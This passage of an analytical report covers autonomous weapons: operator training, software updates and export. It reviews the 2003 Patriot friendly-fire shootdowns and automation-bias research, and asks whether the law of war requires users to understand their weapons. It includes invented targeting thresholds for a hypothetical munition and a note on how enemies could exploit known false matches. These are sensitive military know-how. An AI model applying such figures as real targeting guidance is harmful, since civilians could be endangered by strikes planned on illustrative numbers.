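The page gives counts because "99% accurate" alone would not show how few vehicles the testers tried in fog. The 16 seconds are the 20 seconds of the dive minus the 4 seconds it takes for the signal to arrive and the munition to turn away.

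The traffic limits follow from the formula for the share of matches that are right. Suppose the commander wants at least 90% of matches to be right. If d is the detection rate and f the rate of wrong matches, the highest acceptable number of civilian vehicles for each armoured one is:

civilian vehicles per armoured vehicle = d ÷ (9 × f)

In clear weather this is 0.95 ÷ 0.09, or 10.6. In fog it is 0.80 ÷ 0.45, or 1.8. The page rounds both figures down.

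The law contains no 90% rule, and an attack within these limits could still be unlawful. The limits also hold only if local traffic resembles the traffic in the trials, so they would be far too permissive near a quarry. Counting excavators and bulldozers would be better than counting all vehicles, if reconnaissance can do it.

### When an update makes the training wrong

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense wants tests to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. But each correction may also make something that operators have learned untrue. If a change takes the weapon outside the scope of its earlier senior approval, officials review it again and check the training before fielding. Smaller changes need testing, but the directive doesn't expressly require anyone to retrain the operators. With a new version every two weeks, even quarterly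 reviews of the training would be about six versions apart.

An update can make the weapon more accurate but leave its operators with a false belief about what triggers it. Suppose the engineers retrain the munition's network to stop it from attacking excavators. In repeated trials, wrong matches fall from 10 in 1,000 to 7. The original 10 were all construction machines, while the 7 are 2 construction machines and 5 wheeled cranes. Operators who learned that nothing on wheels would trigger the munition are now mistaken, and an announcement that "accuracy has improved" would make them more confident in that belief.

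Operators need a list of changes by type of object. Engineers could produce one by running the recordings of all 2,400 vehicles from the earlier trials through the new version and noting every vehicle whose score has crossed 0.90 in either direction. The directive already calls for automated testing wherever feasible. Replaying the recordings takes little effort, but it can't reveal a new fault with objects that nobody has recorded.

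Armed forces could also tie an operator's certificate to a software version. A minor update might require only a page describing the changes and a short test, while an update that altered the triggers would require new simulator sessions. Until operators had passed, the unit would keep the old version or not use the weapon. This would slow urgent corrections, so an exception seems reasonable when, in tests, the new version attacks nothing that the old one ignored.

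No schedule of this kind works for software that keeps learning in the field. Puscas notes that such software will learn differently in different places, so instructors can't teach trainees a fixed version of its behaviour.

### Secrets, suppliers and lost test results

An enemy could also use a list of false matches to fool the weapon. For example, enemy troops who learned that the munition attacks hot wrecks could light fires in their own wrecks. Armed forces therefore have good reason to classify such lists, but the operator of a cheap munition may lack the clearance to read them. The U.S. Senate bill limits its explainability requirement to personnel with the necessary clearance. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules may be secret too.

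One compromise is to tell operators what is prohibited but keep the evidence secret. The rule "Do not launch near building sites" reveals less than a table of scores, but an operator who doesn't know that the munition can mistake excavators for targets won't know to apply the rule to a quarry. An enemy could also discover this weakness by watching a few strikes, so hiding it from operators would protect very little. Secrecy is easier to justify for the details of how the software tells real tanks from decoys.

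Manufacturers may treat training data and test results as trade secrets. The directive binds the Department, so a company must disclose this information only if its contract or another law requires it. A SIPRI report described by UNODA examines how states could change military procurement to meet their legal obligations and their commitments on responsible AI. During procurement, states specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer could make payment depend on a full list of false matches, the number and type of objects tested, notice of every update, and permission to run the weapon's software in a simulator. Asking for these after the contract is signed would probably cost more and be less effective.

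Even a complete file may make the system look better than it is. An expert Puscas interviewed said that engineers tend to emphasise where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Independent testers could write the rows on false matches and untested conditions, since they have less reason to defend the product.

The results then have to reach the people who launch the weapon. The directive provides for data collection after a weapon enters service, and S.4697 would add a central repository for incidents and failures. The defence bill would make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS. Testers and legislators would learn of failures this way, but neither the directive nor S.4697 expressly requires anyone to warn other units with the same software. Civil aviation authorities issue mandatory safety notices to everyone who operates an affected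 aircraft. A central office could similarly amend the munition's manual page and suspend use of the munition in conditions like those of the incident until units had confirmed receipt of the change.

Some soldiers are drafting procedures themselves. An article on The Cove offers five drafts for units that use AI in targeting, because the formal doctrine process has not yet released any.

### Short courses and exported weapons

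In wartime, training courses get shorter just as new weapons arrive faster. In cases of urgent military need, Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior reviews, including the check on training before fielding. The waiver clause does not cover the separate duty to certify operators, so that duty should still apply. But the directive sets no minimum course length, so someone under pressure could meet the duty with a very short course.

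Puscas reports a suggestion that operators should start with few autonomous functions and add more as they learn. For the example munition, a two-day course covering false matches, prohibited conditions and abort drills might qualify someone to approve each dive in clear weather over open country. How a neural network works could be taught later. Operators would need longer training and a record of good decisions before launching the munition to search without a data link.

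Jamming makes this difficult. A unit may want the fully autonomous mode because the enemy has cut its data links, so beginners could not use the weapon when commanders most wanted it. Commanders could let beginners launch, but only into small areas that experienced staff had surveyed and approved. This would rely less on beginners' judgement but add to the work of experienced staff, who may be few.

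Exported weapons lose much of this support. The directive binds only the US Department of Defense and subjects foreign sales to existing rules on technology security and disclosure. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the United States gives up exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country. A buyer may receive the munition without the American simulator, the later warnings or any trials in the buyer's climate.

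A manual translated for a foreign buyer could be dangerously wrong. Many armies have tanks of the same Soviet designs as their opponents, so false matches that were rare for the seller's forces could be common for the buyer's. A responsible sale would include trials with the vehicles found in the buyer's country, a course for the buyer's instructors and notice of every fault found later. The buyer should also carry out its own weapon review, since the seller's reviewers assumed different operators and a different battlefield.

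## Does such training work?

The best-documented case of operators failing to catch an automated weapon's mistakes is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a US Army system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies each one partly by how it flies, and a crew in a control station watches the results. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

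In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recounts the history of the automatic mode. An engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, he had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Developers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system that intercepted nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, so when the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to handle each step themselves. The Army was impressed, and Hawley thinks its pride led to complacency.

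### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply.

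The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the target profile as one of eight groups of contributory factors. The profile's designers had drawn on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made it so broad that it matched a Tornado starting its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

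The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

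The crew was fully trained by the Army's standards. Instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. The board believed that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the object first appeared and when it was classified as a missile. A crew trained to be suspicious could have radioed its neighbour within a minute but could have done very little in 10 seconds.

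US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the jet. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. In other words, the crew did what its training had prepared it to do.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher to "ready".

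By Hawley's account, radar interference on 2 April produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should be prepared. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

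Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary doesn't explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, but Hawley's false track would. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since under those settings an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire.

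The two accounts suggest different lessons for training. If Hawley is right, the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, and a drill on modes might have helped. If the official summary is right, operators needed to learn that agreement between similar machines is weak evidence. Suppose each battery misclassifies one track in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will misclassify the same track one time in a million. If the same interference or software fault affects both, they could be wrong together almost as often as either is alone.

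Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley recalls that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, and considers that recommendation unfair.

### What the crews had not learned

Patriot's makers and testers knew that its software could misclassify tracks. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown the problem, but operator training, tactics and unit procedures never took account of it. Developers looked for technical fixes, and the Army let crews go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

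The case therefore can't show whether teaching people about failures works, because the Army had taught nearly the opposite. It shows that crews do learn what their training rewards. It also shows that training was only one of several things that went wrong, as this sorting of the faults makes clear (the F/A-18 column relies mainly on Hawley's account):

| Kind of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
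| Training | Crew taught to fire early and trust the system; no focus on false alarms | Tactical director did not know, or forgot, that a "ready" launcher would fire by itself |
| Design | Profile broad enough to fit a descending jet; no cockpit warning of the IFF failure | False track from radar interference; few points at which a person could step into the automatic process |
| Procedure and equipment | Self-defence rules that permitted the shot; missing IFF codes and communications; flight route planned without regard to Patriot positions | Standby used as an improvised brake; reports that seemed to confirm one another |

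Fixing any one of several design and equipment faults would have prevented a death. The British board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, no matter how readily the crew trusted the system. The tactical director's order would have been harmless if switching a launcher to "ready" had not released a missile.

Teaching operators to trust the system was reasonable in some settings. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage. The board thought a largely automatic system with trusting operators would suit a heavy missile attack. But in the 30 days of fighting, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

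Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in about 20,500. A crew could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing any sign that the software ever made this mistake. But US Patriot units opened fire only 11 times, and those two shootdowns were 18% of them. Operators would have learned from everyday experience that the system was almost always right, but they needed to know how often it was right when it fired.

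### What the Army changed afterwards

The quickest change came after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, withdrew the crews' authority to fire even in self-defence. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but Hawley notes that getting permission often takes longer than crews have to stop a ballistic missile. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came during the campaign. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

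Engineers later replaced the standby trick with a proper control, Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that under Weapon Safe, Patriot cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. The Army also tried a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, because it no longer thought two people in a van could safely run an air battle.

Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. But courses did not become much longer, and the Army still routinely reassigned people before they became proficient. Hawley estimates that it takes several years of full-time work to reach even a journeyman's level.

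In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems. Instructors had held the planned training events in the months before, but the crews did not meet the performance goals. During the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and conditions like those of 2003 kept recurring. More than a decade later, Hawley reported that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

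These discouraging results don't show that good training fails, because the crews had mostly not received it. Hawley's team tried a better kind with an operational Patriot unit, using deliberate practice, in which expert instructors take trainees repeatedly through difficult cases and correct them. Hawley says the trial went well, but gives no scores or comparison with a unit trained the old way. Units could buy the extra training equipment afterwards, but few people adopted the teaching method, which Hawley thought mattered more.

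Part of the reason was administrative. When a test exposes a hardware fault, the programme's managers must produce a plan to correct it, and independent evaluators follow its progress. In 2007 those evaluators could tell the Army's training commands about a training fault but couldn't demand a plan. With the same gap, a tester who found that operators of the example munition couldn't recognise a wrong dive might get a new screen from the manufacturer much sooner than a new course from the army.

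### Warning people and letting them see failures

Experiments can separate the effect of better training from the effects of other changes in an army. They usually test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or for complacency, which means checking too little whether or not an error follows.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that an aid can fail with also showing them failures in training. Twenty-four people ran a simulation of a technical process, with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All knew that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it go wrong during training. Those who had seen failures looked up significantly more information before accepting a diagnosis, although still not always enough. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people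 who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

This is good support for inserting failures into the munition's simulator sessions, but the study had only 24 participants. If they formed two equal groups, a simple comparison would reach statistical significance only with a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so the real benefit could well be smaller than the one observed. More checking is also only a step towards reducing wrong decisions, and a study this small could hardly measure such a reduction.

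Warnings alone have worked less consistently. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested students working singly or in pairs on a simulated flight task. Training about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from the machine, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. An operator with this training might stop the munition from diving at an excavator but still miss a family that the software had not detected beside a tank.

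*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the same idea with professional aircrews. Neither the training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any effect, and two-person crews did no better than pilots working alone. These results suggest that experience or a second person may not make the warnings work.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for an operator's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the 2008 experiment, which Manzey also worked on, because exposure to failures can reduce a bias without removing it. An army may still want that reduction, but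 it shouldn't rely on trained operators to prevent every wrong strike.

### A little knowledge of AI

General teaching about AI might make operators worse at first. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a choice, received advice from a human or an AI aid, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent also made a difference.

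The result is a fair warning against courses that spend their limited time on an impressive introduction to AI. It doesn't quite show that a two-day course is dangerous because it takes operators to the worst point on the curve. Nobody assigned participants to learn more or less about AI, so people with different levels of knowledge may have differed in other ways. Their knowledge was also general. A munition operator who learns that excavators match the profile knows something more useful than how neural networks work, and might become more careful after an hour.

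Training should also guard against too little trust. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were reluctant to rely on targeting software, and Hawley points out that an operator who distrusts a missile-defence system may hold it back during a mass attack. A course that includes only failures could produce operators who abort good and bad engagements alike. Graders would have to count both the good engagements that operators abort and the bad ones they allow.

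### From the laboratory to a war

Laboratory volunteers usually work for hours, not months, and may guess that the experimenter has planted an error. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, described the work of Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Failures are also far more frequent in the laboratory than one in 20,500. This suggests that volunteers check more carefully than crews on a quiet night shift, so training may help less in the field than in the laboratory.

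An operator who might kill someone on their own side has a stronger reason to check than a student who might lose a few points, and so may check more carefully. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit its own battery, and in that position checking feels like the dangerous choice. That pressure would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so results from a calm screen task may not carry over to it.

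Some findings probably do apply to soldiers. Competing tasks weaken monitoring in both novices and experts, and a combat post has more competing tasks than a laboratory. The aircrew experiment and the 2006 Patriot test both used professionals on realistic equipment, and both gave poor results. The difference between being told about failures and experiencing them also seems likely to hold for soldiers, although its size in a military unit is unknown.

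Recent fighting offers individual cases but no clean comparisons. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which had been defending its strike group against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F and nearly hit another. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the ship had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. The US Navy blamed too little integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that people on the ship did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the 152-page investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

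The Army had modelled Patriot's new command post on the combat information centres of cruisers like the *Gettysburg*, but more people and better displays did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18F. The training that the Navy found missing was in how ships and aircraft work together. A single operator with a simulator can't practise that, so it differs from the training in most experiments.

In Ukraine, both sides fly some of the same aircraft and use similar air defences, and Newdick notes that low flying leaves crews even less time to react. According to one claim, a Patriot shot down a Ukrainian F-16 because the units involved had not coordinated. If so, training on automation bias would not have addressed the cause. Drone pilots who use automatic terminal guidance choose the target themselves, so they mainly have to notice if the software switches from the marked vehicle to one next to it.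 Lessons from Patriot's false alarms would prepare them for that only in a general way.

### How much can training make up for?

Hawley comes close to saying that training cannot solve the problem. After decades with Patriot, Hawley considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. A system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would look like. Hawley still recommends training on hard cases, long experience and a habit of wariness, and cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples of high reliability in difficult conditions. In Hawley's view, Patriot units had not reached that standard.

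The example munition shows how training and the choice of place interact. The two areas are the same as before, each with 10 armoured vehicles and either 100 or 1,000 civilian ones, in clear weather. The calculation uses invented figures in which a poorly trained operator stops 40% of wrong dives and a well-trained one stops 80%. The table gives the chance that the munition's first dive hits a civilian vehicle.

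| Operator | 100 civilian vehicles | 1,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No data link, so nobody can stop a dive | 10% | 51% |
| Poorly trained | 6% | 31% |
| Well trained | 2% | 10% |

In both areas, good training cuts the risk to a third of what it is with a poorly trained operator. But the risk is still higher with a well-trained operator over the busy area than with a poorly trained one over the quiet area, and no lower than if nobody were watching the quiet area. Training also helps only when the operator has time to react. If half of the dives start too close for that, even a well-trained operator stops only 40% of the wrong ones.

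Speed, workload and rare failures therefore limit what training can do in the last seconds of an attack. They matter much less before launch, when a commander may have an hour to study traffic counts and decide not to send the weapon into a busy area. If the weapon will fly beyond its data link, this is the only decision the commander can make. Most of the experiments above tested whether people check a machine's advice while it is giving it, rather than how they make decisions before launch.

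Armies could cheaply test whether training improves the earlier decision. They could give trained and untrained commanders 20 possible search areas, with forecasts, traffic counts and a page of trial results, then compare how many dangerous areas and how many safe ones each group rejects.

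## Does the law of war require operators to understand the weapon?

A commander who refuses to send the example munition into a busy area because nobody knows what else it might attack is being careful, and the law may also require the refusal. No treaty article requires people to understand the weapons they use, or requires weapons to be explainable. Some lawyers infer such a duty from the general rules on attacks, but each step of the inference is open to objections.

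### From the rules on attacks to a duty to know

The inference relies on two articles of Additional Protocol I and has four steps:

1. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm (Article 57).
2. They must not use a weapon or method that they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires (Article 51(4)).
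3. With an autonomous weapon, nobody can meet these duties without knowing what will trigger it and where it is likely to go wrong.
4. Therefore someone among those who plan or decide on the attack must have that knowledge.

The first two steps stay close to the treaty's wording, so most of the argument depends on the third. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Corn, 2026) makes the general point that timely and accurate information is often critical to meeting legal duties in war. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because the weapon needs no human decision after that. Whoever activates the munition must therefore judge in advance every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the search, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Someone who does not know what triggers a strike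 cannot identify the possible strikes and so cannot judge them.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, found much the same reasoning in statements by states, campaigners and academics from 2013 to 2021. On this view, awareness of the weapon and its surroundings makes prediction possible, and prediction lets a commander control the result. But Kwik notes that international law has no agreed definition of "meaningful human control", so the phrase can't create a legal duty that the older rules don't impose.

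One objection to the third step is that the munition's software could check whether an object is a tank, so that the commander doesn't have to. According to Bruun and colleagues, states increasingly accept that nothing in IHL prevents people from relying on autonomous functions for part of this work, although they disagree about how far. A commander who relies on the software still needs to know how well it checks, which includes knowing about false matches and the effects of fog and untested objects.

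The munition's threshold of 0.90 shows why. Over a busy area, objects that the software scored at 0.97 on average were about as likely to be civilian as armoured, so a person should have had a great deal of doubt about them despite the high scores. The threshold looks like a coded version of the legal rule that people should hold back when in doubt, but it depends on those scores. Most of the lawyers at a workshop that Bruun and colleagues ran in 2022 thought that coded doubt could be an extra safeguard but should not replace human judgement.

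### Which states the rules bind

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel and India are among those that have not. They are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The main guide to customary law is a study that the ICRC published in 2005. In 2006, US government lawyers questioned whether the study cited enough actual practice, so the United States does not necessarily accept a rule as customary because the study lists it.

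| Duty | Article of the Protocol | States outside the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Make no indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Custom binds them, but states disagree about how specific a "specific military objective" must be |
| Take feasible precautions | 57 | Custom binds them to the main duties, but states disagree about what these demand of a weapon's users |
| Review new weapons | 36 | Probably no customary duty, though some lawyers disagree |
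| Make legal advisers available | 82 | The 2005 study counts this as custom; the practice behind it is less settled |
| Teach the armed forces the law | 83 | The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, contain a similar duty |
| Make commanders prevent and report breaches | 87 | Custom holds commanders responsible for crimes they should have prevented; the status of the article's other details is less clear |

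The inference relies on the two articles with the firmest basis in customary law, so it applies to American commanders even though the United States never ratified the Protocol.

The last three duties in the table support the inference less than their titles suggest, because they are mainly about knowledge of the law. Article 83 requires states to teach the Conventions and the Protocol, but doesn't mention how weapons work. Still, a legal adviser who has never heard of the munition's false matches can tell a commander the rule on distinction but can't give much help in applying it. Article 87 supports the inference slightly more, because it requires commanders to make sure that their subordinates know their legal obligations and to act to prevent breaches. A commander therefore has reason to find out which uses of the munition would lead to a breach.

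### What a weapon review has to establish

Bruun and colleagues report that the Article 36 duty to review new weapons is not recognised as customary law, although many states outside the Protocol consider reviews good practice, and the United States requires them as a matter of policy. The GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) lists legal reviews among the measures states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations, which fits the view that not every state has a duty to conduct them. But using an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful whether or not the state has reviewed it, so Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, think every state has an interest in checking.

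A reviewer needs technical knowledge of a particular kind, as a case about a much older weapon shows. In 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb. As Kwik and van Engers recount, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal later regarded the Orkan as indiscriminate because its characteristics prevented its users from directing it at specific targets in the city. To reach that conclusion, a lawyer has to know how widely the rockets scatter at a given range, but not how their motors burn. For the autonomous munition, the equivalent of scatter is a list of the objects it mistakes for tanks rather than a single figure, and that list changes with the place and the weather.

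The ICRC says a reviewer can anticipate how an autonomous weapon will operate only if the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable. Kwik and van Engers think a learned target profile makes this hard, because trials can't cover every situation the weapon will meet. They also point out that the law has never required perfect accuracy, which no weapon has ever had. Nobody has settled how much reliability is enough when an unexpected failure is always possible.

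A reviewer can deal with part of that uncertainty by approving a weapon only for certain conditions. For the munition, the approval might cover dry open country in summer and exclude snow and towns. This condenses months of technical study into an instruction that a commander can follow quickly. Where states conduct the review properly, it therefore also produces most of the knowledge that Articles 51 and 57 will later require.

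### Does "feasible" excuse ignorance?

Article 57 requires only what is feasible, which is usually defined generously as what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A commander under fire might say there was no time to study a trial report.

That excuse is sometimes valid. Bruun and colleagues find broad agreement that the law doesn't demand certainty, and that commanders may decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. States have proposed standards for users such as "reasonably certain" or "sufficient assurance", but haven't agreed on one. If a column of refugees turns onto a road that was empty in every recent picture, the commander may have done everything the law requires.

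Ignorance of the weapon is harder to excuse than ignorance of the battlefield. The enemy controls much of what a commander can learn about the battlefield, but the army's own testers knew before the war how the weapon performed in fog. A commander who has no time to obtain their report can still wait for the fog to lift or choose another weapon. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. Its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Bruun and colleagues cite, says that commanders identifying a target should seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. The ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4) does not contain the word "feasible".

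The excuse also depends on the kind of ignorance. States and experts seem to agree that a strike caused by an unintended and unforeseen malfunction or mistake is not a violation if the attacker took due care. Suppose the munition dives at a combine harvester, and its manual lists harvesters as untested and warns of wrong dives. Nobody foresaw this particular strike, but the army knew it couldn't predict how the munition would respond to harvesters, and launching over a harvest anyway is hard to describe as due care. The commander would have a much better defence if the munition had instead attacked a kind of object that it had correctly ignored in hundreds of well-designed trials.

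This seems to reward an army that tests little and records nothing, because its commanders would have no warning to ignore. But under the ICRC's rule against launching without knowing what else could trigger the weapon, a commander who launches without that information has no defence. The rule works less well when a commander receives confident but wrong information, because the fault then lies with whoever skipped the trials.

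Article 57 may not cover a weapon's developers. The workshop's participants generally accepted that the duty to take precautions in an attack is not, on its face, about weapon design. Some thought it still obliged states to choose designs that let users take precautions later, but others disagreed. Article 36 fills this gap for parties to the Protocol. For other states, the broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations might fill it, but lawyers have not settled whether that duty applies at the design stage. This is probably the weakest point in the inference, which gives the person who launches a weapon a duty to know how it behaves but leaves it much less certain that the state that built it has a duty to find out.

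### Can an institution know on the operator's behalf?

Participants in the same workshop named six kinds of information that a user of an autonomous weapon should have. For the munition, different people would be the first to have each kind.

| What a user should know | For the example munition | Who learns it first |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapon could strike in this area and period | Enemy tanks and troop carriers, but also excavators and armoured ambulances | Testers and intelligence staff |
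| What decides whether and when it strikes | The first object that scores 0.90 or more | Developers |
| Which surroundings affect how it works | Fog, heavy rain, dawn and dusk | Testers |
| How and when the user can step in | Within 16 seconds in a dive from 1 kilometre, and never without a data link | Developers and trainers |
| What matters for the lawfulness of this attack | Where the ambulances, the clinic and the traffic are | Intelligence staff and legal advisers |
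| The risk of errors and misidentification | 1 wrong match per 100 civilian vehicles in clear weather, 5 in fog | Testers |

No one starts out with all the relevant knowledge about a weapon, and the law doesn't clearly require any one person to have it. Article 57 refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", in the plural. The United States argues that responsible commands carry out these duties by dividing them, so that one officer decides whether a precaution is feasible and a unit elsewhere delivers a warning. Kwik and van Engers also favour dividing the work. They think it unrealistic to expect a commander to analyse an algorithm while lives are at stake, and would have testers pass on simple rules about when not to use it.

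The army can hold the evidence on the operator's behalf, but the conclusions still have to reach the people who make the decision. Suppose a test centre knows that excavators trigger the munition, and an intelligence cell knows that the search area contains a quarry. Between them they have all the facts the army needs, but if neither tells the commander, nobody planning the attack can connect them. It would then be odd to say that the army had done everything feasible to verify its targets.

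Operators also need some of this knowledge themselves because Article 57 requires an attacker to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is unlawful or that the strike would do excessive harm to civilians. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. For a munition with a working data link, that may well be the operator. An operator who can't tell a wrong dive from a right one won't know when to stop the attack, and 16 seconds is too short to consult a file held at headquarters. If there is no data link, the decision to attack rests entirely on what people knew before launch.

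### Must the user know the reasons, or only the effects?

Soldiers have always used weapons they couldn't explain, so one objection is that the law can't suddenly require operators to understand neural networks. Few pilots, for example, could describe how a bomb's receiver works out its position from satellite signals, and nobody thinks this makes their attacks unlawful.

The objection is sound against a duty of technical understanding, but the main defenders of a duty to know don't ask for one. Several participants in the 2022 workshop said that requiring users to have deep technical knowledge would be neither legally nor practically feasible. The ICRC also uses the example of the guided bomb. A pilot need not know how the guidance was built, but does need to know whether it follows satellite signals, which the enemy can fake, or a laser, which the enemy can block with smoke. Similarly,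 the munition's user needs to know that it depends on two cameras and that fog weakens both.

The comparison with older weapons also leaves out an important difference. Bruun and colleagues observe that with autonomous weapons, the doubt is about what the weapon will hit. Legal arguments about how much a commander must foresee with large bombs mostly concerned secondary effects, such as a hospital losing power because a blast cut the supply.

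A sharper version of the objection is that users must foresee a weapon's effects but need not know the reasons for them. The treaty's wording supports this. An attacker must be able to "direct" a weapon and "limit" its effects, and must weigh the harm it may "expect" against the advantage it "anticipates". All of these words concern results, so a long record of trials could be enough to satisfy every one, even if the attacker doesn't know why the weapon produces those results.

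The ICRC goes further than the wording of the law. It says that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with international humanitarian law if it prevents a user from being able to "understand, predict or explain" its output, because using it would amount to firing blind. Taken literally, the "or" would rule out a weapon whose output the user can predict very well but can't explain. The ICRC's reason doesn't support ruling out every such weapon. A commander who sends one over desert after testers have tried it on every kind of object found there is not firing blind, even if nobody can say which features of a tank its neural network relies on.

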